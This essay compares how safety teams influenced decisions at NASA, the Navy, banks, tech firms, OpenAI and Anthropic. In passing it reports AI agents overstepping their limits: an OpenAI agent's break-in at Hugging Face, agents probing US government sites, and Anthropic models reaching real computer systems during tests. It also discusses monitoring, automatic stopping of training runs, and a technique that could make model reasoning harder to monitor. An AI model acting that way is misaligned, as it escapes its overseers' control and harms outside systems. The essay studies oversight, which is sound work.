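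This safety case gave OpenAI a reason to stop that did not depend on anyone being hurt, though such documents can look like paperwork. NASA managers kept flying the shuttle after foam strikes because earlier flights had survived them. OpenAI could have similarly dismissed the incident because its agent had only contacted a public chatbot, but it treated the failure of the assumption as the problem.

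In August, OpenAI told its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In September, the monitoring system detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert had top priority, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

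Around the end of the pause, OpenAI also shelved a planned launch of Astra because the model had failed the company's safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. The Astra decision is the best evidence so far that safety results could stop a flagship product. The case differs somewhat from GPT-4o's, because Astra failed formal tests, while blocking GPT-4o would have meant giving a few people's impressions more weight than good measurements.

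### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff while the most capable models were still on hold, or just afterwards. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in with another research group. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, the kind of document that had just prompted the company to stop training.

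On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and separate statements on social media. They disputed the reasons OpenAI had given them.

| Dismissed employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the rules as they then stood |
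| Wang | She had accessed an executive's e-mail | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported an accidental click within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He shared no company secrets, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents |

All three also denied giving The Information the material for an article about a technique that might make the Astra model's reasoning harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

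According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations to give outside auditors access, ensure models can still be monitored, and let safety researchers speak openly with outsiders.

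The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. If Korbak gave METR a document that he thought its investigators needed but OpenAI thought was too sensitive to share, he could truthfully say he was doing his job, and the company could truthfully say he mishandled information. They would disagree about what the rules allowed. OpenAI called its policies "clear", but the three wrote that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while they worked on it.

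Dated copies of those rules might settle that point. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, only that it had found a pattern of misconduct. METR declined to comment to NPR. Outsiders cannot establish what information the three shared, whether their views on safety affected the decision to fire them, or whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. Records that a court could demand in a whistleblower case would be better evidence than anything either side has published.

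The three also want to defend their reputations, and OpenAI would be embarrassed if it had fired people for talking to investigators it had invited in. The company may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees, so its silence is only weak evidence that it has something to hide.

Even if all three dismissals were justified, the remaining OpenAI researchers may now be afraid to answer an evaluator's question. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". One of the Dutch compliance officers had described a similar effect of unexplained dismissals. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules for contact with outside groups, as requested in the letter.

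OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations means little until the company has to give something up to follow them. Altman had promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's on 12 September. OpenAI will have acted on part of the letter if METR gets that access and can publish criticism, but it will have placated the people it dismissed if the access never comes.

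### "It is failing to achieve the level of care"

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in early October. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch and "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary. OpenAI had done well by trial and error, but Robinson thought the errors were becoming too dangerous for that approach. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants by planning slowly and adding enough layers of protection that one mistake could not cause a disaster.

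Leike had complained about resources and priorities, while Robinson complained about speed. His complaint would apply even if everyone at OpenAI respected the safety staff, because a reviewer who has a week to examine a model may miss something even with her colleagues' full attention. In an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), he went further and called the company's culture broken.

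OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The September pause partly supports this reply, since a company concerned only with speed would not have stopped its best models for 11 days. But OpenAI stopped them after a safeguard had failed, which is close to the trial and error that Robinson was criticising.

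### What OpenAI changed in November

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and use by the public. OpenAI must review both the model and its safeguards before each wider use. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

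This moves the review to before employees get access to the model. Ethics staff at other companies often saw a model only shortly before launch. An earlier review can find a problem before the product has a launch date. It also matters because a model that employees use can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's own source code, where mistakes could do harm before the public sees the model.

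OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. This resembles the SUBSAFE principle that the people who want to go ahead must show that it is safe. But OpenAI would be judging its own safety case. It also called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

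OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That would have done little to shorten the two and a half hours in September if most of the delay came from people deciding what to do. OpenAI addressed that delay separately, by having the system automatically stop a training job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Like an exhausted error budget, the signal triggers an action that people agreed to beforehand.

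The new measures leave more room for disagreement when the evidence is ambiguous. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the advisory group settles any disagreement. The report doesn't name anyone below the company's leadership who could stop a training run over leadership's objection. Leadership could reject the group's advice under the 2025 framework, and the November measures, as reported, don't remove that power.

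### Did concern or the break-in change OpenAI's mind?

OpenAI cited the break-in and the evidence about Astra as its reasons for the August pause. According to Forlini, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. The company had an interest in saying so, because it would rather look careful than embarrassed. The reasons for the pause and for the safeguards therefore need to be considered separately.

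The case for prior concern is strongest for Astra. OpenAI had decided years earlier that a "Critical" model needed safeguards during development, and its evaluators found that Astra might be Critical. Astra had not taken part in the attack, and the finding should have slowed the model even without the break-in. But the judgement that OpenAI "could not rule out" the danger left some discretion, and executives who had just dealt with a break-in may have been readier to accept that judgement.

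The wider monitoring and stronger isolation look more like a response to the attack. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought most dangerous, and had not monitored every training run where models used tools. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped some research jobs and began to rebuild the environments they ran in. It is unclear whether managers had refused earlier requests from safety staff for these changes, or whether the safety teams had never asked because they too had underestimated the danger.

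The September pause is harder to classify. It looks like precaution because no serious harm had occurred, but OpenAI was also under much more scrutiny than before the summer. Hundreds of its employees had signed a public call for slower development in July, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt training to hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. That was five days after the affected training run. The company may have needed those five days to investigate, or publicity may have hastened the wider pause.

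The evidence suggests that the break-in determined how much and how quickly OpenAI changed, while the framework and safety cases let its staff turn alarm into particular decisions. Ahlawat and her colleagues found that a crisis let ethics staff make bigger changes than they could at other times. A safety team can use that opportunity if it already has a proposal ready. Superalignment and AGI Readiness had no comparable opportunity, and OpenAI closed both.

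This is also why the pauses don't yet show how OpenAI would treat a warning in a quiet year. Microsoft stopped work on Windows after a run of attacks in 2001, but two decades later it had drifted from its promises. OpenAI will find it harder to defend the monitoring costs it accepted in August if its models cause no further incidents for several years.

### Closer to the researchers, or under them?

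The merger of July 2026 could have made the safety teams stronger or weaker. Safety staff who sit with researchers hear about a training run earlier, understand it better, and can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. At Eastern, the radiation staff won cooperation by being in the laboratories every fortnight. Glaese, who now led both sides, told reporters in August that OpenAI had "requirements and expectations for safe development", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Researchers can less easily treat an instruction as an outsider's complaint when it comes from the executive who sets their priorities.

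However, the same executive can settle a disagreement before anyone else hears of it. If a safety researcher wants to stop a run and the run's leader wants to continue, Glaese has to choose between two people whose success she is responsible for. NASA's quality director at Marshall had a similar problem, because he reported to the man in charge of developing shuttle hardware.

The events since July fit both readings. OpenAI stopped training twice and shelved a launch while safety staff reported to a research executive, so the merger didn't prevent expensive safety decisions. But as far as is publicly known, leadership agreed with the safety staff each time. The arrangement's weakness would appear only when they disagreed, and the public might not learn of the disagreement.

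The three researchers wrote in their letter that employees "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" until the week of their dismissal, almost three months after the merger. Balesni had also discussed limits on hard-to-monitor models with board members and senior executives. Having just lost their jobs, the three had reason to praise the old culture in order to condemn what replaced it, but no obvious reason to defend the merger. Their account suggests that the change of reporting line did not by itself silence them, and that they thought the dismissals might silence others.

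The five facts show how the arrangements changed.

| Fact to record | Superalignment, 2023–24 | Preparedness, to July 2026 | Safety teams from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To whom the team reported | Sutskever and Leike | By late 2025, the head of Safety Systems | Jain, then Glaese, who also had research duties |
| What it could stop | Nothing | Nothing alone; leadership could reject the advisory group's recommendations | Activity behind serious alerts, jointly with security and research staff; leadership still decides on releases |
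| Who controlled its resources | OpenAI's managers, who had promised 20% of computing power | OpenAI's managers | OpenAI's managers, who gave safety research priority in the new secure environments |
| How colleagues described it | Altman agreed with Leike that there was "a lot more to do" | No nickname on record; OpenAI denied closing it | The company praised the dismissed researchers' recommendations but said they had broken its trust |
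| What happened to one specific warning | Leike's complaints about computing power did not secure the promised share | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and added safeguards | OpenAI slowed Astra's development when it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability |

On this record, OpenAI gave its safety staff more influence over decisions in 2026 than the Superalignment team had, but through rules and monitoring rather than more independence. The main way for safety staff to bypass the research executives is to go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to the committee, but by then they no longer worked at OpenAI.

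## Anthropic and the July 2026 statement by AI company employees

Many executives and engineers at Anthropic already shared the safety staff's fears, whereas OpenAI's safety staff had to persuade executives who were also responsible for research. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the company has long presented itself as more responsible than the other leading laboratories. If dismissive colleagues were the only problem, a warning at Anthropic should easily change a decision.

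Anthropic's founders had also built language models themselves. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes how several of them developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it gets larger and trains on more data. Their team then led the work on GPT-3, one of the first modern language models. This history made it hard for an engineer at Anthropic to dismiss safety as the worry of people who had never built anything.

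### Who decides and who can object

Anthropic's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks date from September 2023. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the decision goes through four steps.

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for gaps and weak arguments, and outside experts usually comment too.
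3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the employees' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors.

The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision after the other two have made it, but they must approve it if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from its rivals' models. A company in a race would find that argument especially tempting, so an extra check is sensible here.

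The Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than most safety staff at other technology firms. The officer approves decisions about training and release, reviews major contracts, and oversees whether the work gets enough resources. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

The officer also receives reports that someone has broken the policy, some of which may concern decisions the officer approved. Staff can therefore report to someone else, anonymously or not, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to protect people who report, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see the Risk Report without redactions, so they could notice if the public version was misleading and object, though they can't stop a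 launch.

### The promise to pause

Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability, and implied that the company would otherwise pause. In May 2025 it activated the first of the stricter sets, which included filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. When Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether a model had reached a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway.

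On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but moved some harder ones, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: ambiguous test results made it hard to convince other companies and governments that a threshold mattered, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards. The new policy adds that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

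Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. They at first disliked the change, partly because a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. They warmed to it mainly because the new policy requires Anthropic to publish its Risk Reports and a list of safety goals, which tell outsiders more about its reasoning and plans, although the company still largely reports on itself. They also worried less than some other critics about losing the promise to pause, partly because they already thought a pause unlikely. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

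In Meyer and Rowan's terms, Anthropic closed a possible gap between policy and practice by weakening the policy. That is more honest than leaving in place a promise it expected to break. But a researcher who thought a model was too dangerous could once have pointed to the promise, and now also has to argue about what other companies would do.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, most firmly when it has the least to lose by waiting. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. For example, the promise would require Anthropic to wait if it were a year ahead and needed two months to finish a safeguard, but not if a rival were two weeks behind, although it might still choose to pause.

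### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned about two weeks before the revision and publicly warned of a "world in peril" (Good Morning America, *Expert at AI company resigns with warning of 'world in peril'*, 2026). He was worried about other crises as well as AI, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, at the company and elsewhere, to let values govern actions. He didn't describe a specific decision in which safety staff were overruled, so his letter is weak evidence about how Anthropic treated their warnings.

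Jacob Coxon, who resigned on 8 September, worked directly on building models rather than on a safety team. His area was pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought employees at OpenAI, where he had worked before, had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's employees had internalized them, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

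Two of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to make a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

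Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, which limits what he could have seen. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would. He left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in making Anthropic look powerful, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

### A warning that everyone believes

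Coxon's colleagues could accept his warning completely and still carry on. In a hypothetical race between two AI companies, everyone at both puts the chance of disaster at 10%. If both companies stopped until better safeguards were ready, the chance would fall to 5%. If only the more careful company stopped, it would rise to 11%, because the less careful one would take the lead.

The careful company will keep going unless it knows that the other company will stop. If a safety researcher proves that the danger is twice as great, the three figures change to 20%, 10% and 22%, but the decision stays the same, even though nobody has dismissed her or called her a zealot. Her evidence would help only if it also changed what the other company did.

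The argument depends on the 11%. If stopping alone would instead reduce the chance of disaster to 9%, perhaps because the shock would push governments to act, the careful company should stop. Nobody can measure that chance, and the people estimating it work for a company that profits from continuing. Coxon said his colleagues' fear of competitors sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pressing ahead.

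The example also assumes that the careful company wants only to avoid disaster. A company that wanted the profits of finishing first might keep racing even after its rival had stopped. Anthropic presents itself as the first kind of company. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Lawfare, it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Outsiders can't test that claim without a way to verify that the other developers have slowed down or paused.

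### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic had issued no corporate response to Coxon by the following day, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". The company argues that if it left the frontier, it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. It has also proposed, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments, including its own.

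Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. Nolan reports that after its models got into real computer systems during tests in the summer of 2026, the company took steps to pause training while it investigated. Competition evidently doesn't rule out every delay, but pausing for many months with a rival close behind would be much harder.

Shared concern did not prevent an ordinary failure at Anthropic. The company activated its filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters. Engineers who fear biological weapons can still forget to check a system, so the failure does not show that anyone doubted the danger.

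Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, in its August 2026 Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi writes that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because this one contained alarming information the company did not have to publish. This supports Anthropic's claim that it gave up a promise it might not keep in exchange for more openness.

| Fact to record | Anthropic, 2026 |
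|---|---|
| To whom the team reported | The policy sets no reporting line for safety researchers; the Responsible Scaling Officer decides jointly with the chief executive |
| What it could stop | Training or release, if the officer withholds approval; the policy doesn't cover a disagreement with the chief executive |
| Who controlled its resources | Anthropic's management, with the officer overseeing whether they are sufficient |
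| How colleagues described it | Coxon, from outside the safety teams, said colleagues earnestly believed that AI could kill everyone |
| What happened to one specific warning | Anthropic added filters when it could not rule out that its models might help make biological weapons, but left out its contractors' platforms for 11 months |

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several AI companies addressed the race directly in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month. The signatories argue that companies may soon automate AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately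 pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories want the option to slow down later. They are not calling for a stop now, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. In the example of the two companies, they are asking for a way to check that both have stopped.

Many of the signatories run research rather than safety, including Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Amodei and Jared Kaplan. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. A safety researcher at either company can now quote the head of research to support her concern. That would have greatly helped the ethics staff at other firms who had to introduce themselves to one product team after another.

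John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". An engineer may be worried but assume that her colleagues are not, while they assume the same about her. Once they have all signed in public, everyone knows that the others are worried, and knows that the others know it too, which makes it easier to propose a joint slowdown. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

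The US government was unlikely to be receptive. The Trump administration had resisted moves to rein in AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), and the president described AI as a contest with China: "Whoever wins with AI wins." The objection has some force, because if China ignored a pause, the race would continue with fewer American companies in it. The signatories reply that the effort has to be international, but they don't explain how to get China to join. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break competition law, which is another reason to involve a government.

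The signatures are good evidence that concern about AI is respectable among senior researchers, but poor evidence of what happens when a safety researcher asks for a training run to stop. Signing committed nobody to give anything up, and people who disagreed could decline to sign. It also took little courage to sign after the chief executive had done so. Chen signed the statement in the same month that he placed OpenAI's safety teams under a research executive. On 28 August, a month after the statement appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

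None of this contradicts the statement, which asks for a way to slow everyone down. But a manager could sincerely sign it, then refuse a request to delay a launch on the grounds that no such way exists. Pachocki went further in September, saying he favoured voluntary steps by the laboratories to slow down as well as binding rules.

### "Doomers"

When a whole company shares its safety staff's fears, outsiders can call the whole company zealots. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made that accusation easier in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management among its enemies. He wrote that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but companies have departments with those names, and the people in them had some reason to take it personally.

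Andreessen argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called those deaths a form of murder. He is right that delay can cause deaths, and a safety team that ignores this is making a mistake. But his accusation is at least as moralistic as anything Coxon wrote, and his firm invests in technology companies.

"Doomer", the common word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, covers very different people. Amodei, whose company builds the technology as fast as its rivals do, said in 2025 that being called a doomer made him very angry. Fortune (2025) described the industry as divided into an "Nvidia camp" and an "Anthropic camp". By September 2026 the word was ordinary enough to appear in a business magazine's headline, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

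Some politicians responded to Coxon much as a sceptical product manager might. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a senior member of a congressional committee said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Dozens of other members of Congress, however, called for urgent action.

*‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 5 October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach". Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He wanted Amodei to talk more about how the technology could defend the country.

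The question is good, but it is wrong to accuse Amodei of alarmism if he believes what he says. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, and a chief executive who kept quiet about this one would mislead investors. Moreno's letter also doesn't address whether the risk is real.

### When agreement proves little

Critics argue more convincingly that agreement inside Anthropic may come from groupthink or self-interest. People who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to join a company founded on concern about it, and those who find the danger unbearable may leave, as Coxon did. The people who stay tend to believe both that AI could be catastrophic and that their company should keep building it. Agreement among a thousand such employees is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who reached the same view independently. Marks's remark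 about senior staff is consistent with their knowing more, but also with the company promoting people who think like its founders.

Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. In *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, the discussion forum version of the same essay, it wrote of its forecast of rapid progress that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

Researchers outside Anthropic share this fear. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. A narrower danger can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the answers are evidence that many researchers were worried, but not of how likely the disaster is. Hubinger's figure should be treated with the same caution.

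The fear can also be good for business. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and the belief that a responsible company must stay at the frontier justifies raising money, hiring and launching products, which any ambitious company would want to do anyway. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at a research group critical of the industry, argues in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She also thinks Anthropic has neglected present harms, such as chatbots' everyday errors, because it focuses on future catastrophes.

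Self-interest doesn't make a belief false, and Coxon gave up money to express his. But Anthropic would have said most of the same things whether it was sincere or marketing itself. Its choices are better evidence when they require a sacrifice, and its record there is mixed. It paid for safeguards when its tests were ambiguous and paused some training after its models misbehaved, but it also withdrew the promise that could have required the largest sacrifice.

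## Which arrangements gave safety staff influence

Most Anthropic staff seem to have shared the safety researchers' fears, while scientists at Eastern joked about the radiation group after it left the room. Both safety teams sometimes got colleagues to give something up, so popularity explains only part of a safety team's influence. The table compares the main cases by the same five facts as before.

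| Case | Reported to | Could stop | Who controlled its resources | How colleagues described it | What happened to one warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1986 | Mostly managers whose work it checked | Nothing on the eve of launch; it was absent | Largely the spaceflight programme | Nobody mentioned it | Fears about the cold never reached it |
| NASA, 2003 | Several chains, some inside the shuttle programme | A launch, by withholding a signature | Largely the shuttle programme | Low prestige | Its top official deferred to shuttle managers over the pictures |
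| Navy's SUBSAFE, 2003 | A directorate, separately from the programme manager | Certification for sea | The Navy | "Central to the culture", according to an admiral | Auditors found lax standards, and the Navy reviewed the whole programme |
| HBOS, 2004 | The finance director | Nothing on record | Not on record | Low status | The bank kept growing, and Moore lost his job |
| Eastern's radiation group | The provost, later a safety manager | Unlicensed use of materials | The university | A "nuisance" | Its rule on closed doors survived |
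| Eastern's biosafety group | The same | The same | The same | A "shotgun blast" of instructions | The university abolished its rule on closed doors |
| Yahoo's security team, 2014–16 | The security chief | Not even an old password | Mayer, according to employees | "The Paranoids" | Yahoo told 26 users about a theft that affected hundreds of millions |
| Harris at Microsoft | Managers outside the product group | Nothing | Product managers, for the repair | They agreed the problem was serious, he said | Hackers used the weakness before Microsoft fixed it |
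| Google's reliability engineers | Managers separate from the product teams | Launches, once the error budget is spent | Google's management | Old opponents over launches | A spent budget freezes launches |
| Facebook's Civic Integrity, 2020 | Chakrabarti, then Rosen's larger unit | Nothing on its own | Facebook's executives | "Idealists" | Zuckerberg set a condition that the reshare fix could hardly meet |
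| Twitter's trust and safety, 2022 | Roth, then Musk | Posts, under rules Musk could rewrite | Musk | Politically biased, in Musk's view | Musk sold the check marks, and impostors bought them |
| Google's Ethical AI, 2020 | Kacholia, then Dean | No product on record | Research managers | Nearly 2,700 employees backed Gebru | Google ordered the authors to retract the paper or remove its employees' names |
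| OpenAI's Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike | Nothing | Managers, despite a promised share | Altman agreed with Leike's criticism | Complaints about computing power did not secure the share |
| OpenAI's safety teams from July 2026 | Jain, then Glaese, who also had research duties | Activity behind serious alerts; leadership decides on releases | OpenAI's managers | No nickname on record | OpenAI slowed Astra's development |
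| Anthropic, 2026 | No line set for researchers; an officer decides with the chief executive | Training or release, if the officer withholds approval | Management, with the officer checking | Many colleagues shared its fears | The company added filters but missed its contractors for 11 months |

None of these columns alone determines the outcome. The two groups at Eastern had the same reporting line, stop authority and funding source, yet only one kept its unpopular rule.

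### Reporting lines and stop authority

A separate reporting line lets safety staff get a warning past a manager who has a reason to bury it. SUBSAFE's safety office does not answer to the programme manager whose schedule it might upset, and American banks whose risk officer reported to the board had smaller share-price losses in the 2008 crisis. But a separate line can't make a board listen. Moore presented his findings to the HBOS board and still lost his job. It also doesn't give safety officials evidence of their own. NASA's top safety official worked outside the shuttle programme, and he left the decision about pictures to the people inside it.

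When safety staff have the authority to stop work, the people who want to proceed have to persuade them. The Navy's safety office can hold up a submarine without proving that it would sink. When a security adviser at Microsoft withheld approval, an executive had to either fix the problem or take responsibility for shipping the product.

This power fails when the people who hold it have come to think like everyone else. NASA's safety staff could refuse to sign for a launch, but they let the shuttle fly with foam loss classed as an accepted risk. The power is also too drastic for small, frequent problems. Both of Eastern's groups had a say over who could use dangerous materials, but nobody was going to shut down a laboratory over a propped-open door. For problems like that, the groups needed researchers' cooperation, which the radiation group had earned by doing menial work for the researchers.

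### Money and embedded staff

A manager who controls a safety team's money can weaken the team without disputing its findings. NASA's shuttle programme paid for its own safety checks, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask managers for the chips the company had promised it. The Navy's safety office gets its money from outside the programmes it audits, so a programme manager can't save money by ordering less scrutiny.

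OpenAI's later requirement to monitor its training runs is harder to underfund, but it protects only that monitoring. A researcher who wants to study a danger nobody else has thought of yet still needs a manager's approval.

Safety staff who are embedded with the people they oversee get information early, and often goodwill. Eastern's radiation staff were in the laboratories at least every two weeks but didn't work for the professors who ran the labs, so they could annoy a professor without annoying their own boss. Marshall's quality staff were also close to the engineers, but they lacked that freedom because their director reported to the man in charge of developing shuttle hardware.

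Companies that move safety staff into other teams usually change both things at once, as Facebook did with Civic Integrity and Microsoft did with most of its ethics team.

### Rules agreed in advance and outside backing

Google's error budgets and OpenAI's capability thresholds both had an effect because people accepted them before they knew which launch would suffer. Google's engineers wrote that an error budget removes the politics from their negotiations with developers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the budget moves the politics to an earlier stage, when reliability engineers persuade executives to value long-term reputation over the next release. Executives can often still override the budget, but they then have to go through a formal review of what went wrong, which makes an override burdensome.

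A rule agreed in advance can also work against safety staff. Zuckerberg's condition that a fix must not materially reduce "meaningful social interactions" was clear, and integrity engineers could look it up before proposing anything. Rules also last only as long as the firm wants them. Anthropic, for example, dropped its implied promise to pause. Kroll and colleagues think a firm can bind itself when this serves its long-term business interests, as it does with preventing downtime. Where safety conflicts with both the firm's short-term and long-term interests, they expect that pressure will have to come from outside.

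Outside backing helps safety staff because refusing them then has consequences, and because they don't have to make a moral case. AI ethics workers found that a concern became hard to ignore once a lawyer said the law required action. A court order will limit teenagers' time on Meta's platforms, a change Meta's own researchers would have struggled to achieve. But an outsider who only gives advice may change nothing. Congress's auditors told NASA in 1990 to fund its safety staff centrally, and NASA still hadn't done so 13 years later. Britain's financial regulator knew for years that HBOS's risk function was weak and wrote the bank letters about it.

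### Independent and involved

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, congressional staff asked David Woods, a researcher who had advised the accident inquiry, how to design a safety organisation. He answered with four criteria, as he recounts in *How to design a safety organization*, a book chapter first published in 2006.

- Independent: the organisation can challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk. It has its own funding, and its leaders are accountable to someone outside the normal chain of command.
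- Involved: it takes part in everyday decisions, such as granting waivers and defining what counts as an anomaly.
- Informed: it finds out how people actually work, which may differ from how managers imagine they work.
- Informative: it uses that knowledge to show the firm where to act.

Woods points out that these criteria conflict, and the conflict between independence and involvement is the hardest to avoid. An independent group brings unwelcome news, so managers tend to keep it away from real decisions and busy with irrelevant counts. Even a group represented in senior management can be out of touch with the work. A group closer to the work depends on line managers for access and has more reason to please them.

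Woods describes the usual result as "cold water and an empty gun". The safety organisation raises doubts about a project, but when its managers ask how to fix the problem without missing their deadline, the safety organisation has nothing to offer. Woods therefore wants it to control money for helping them, for example by training people to respond to anomalies. Firms need this help most when they are under the most pressure, which is also when they find it hardest to afford.

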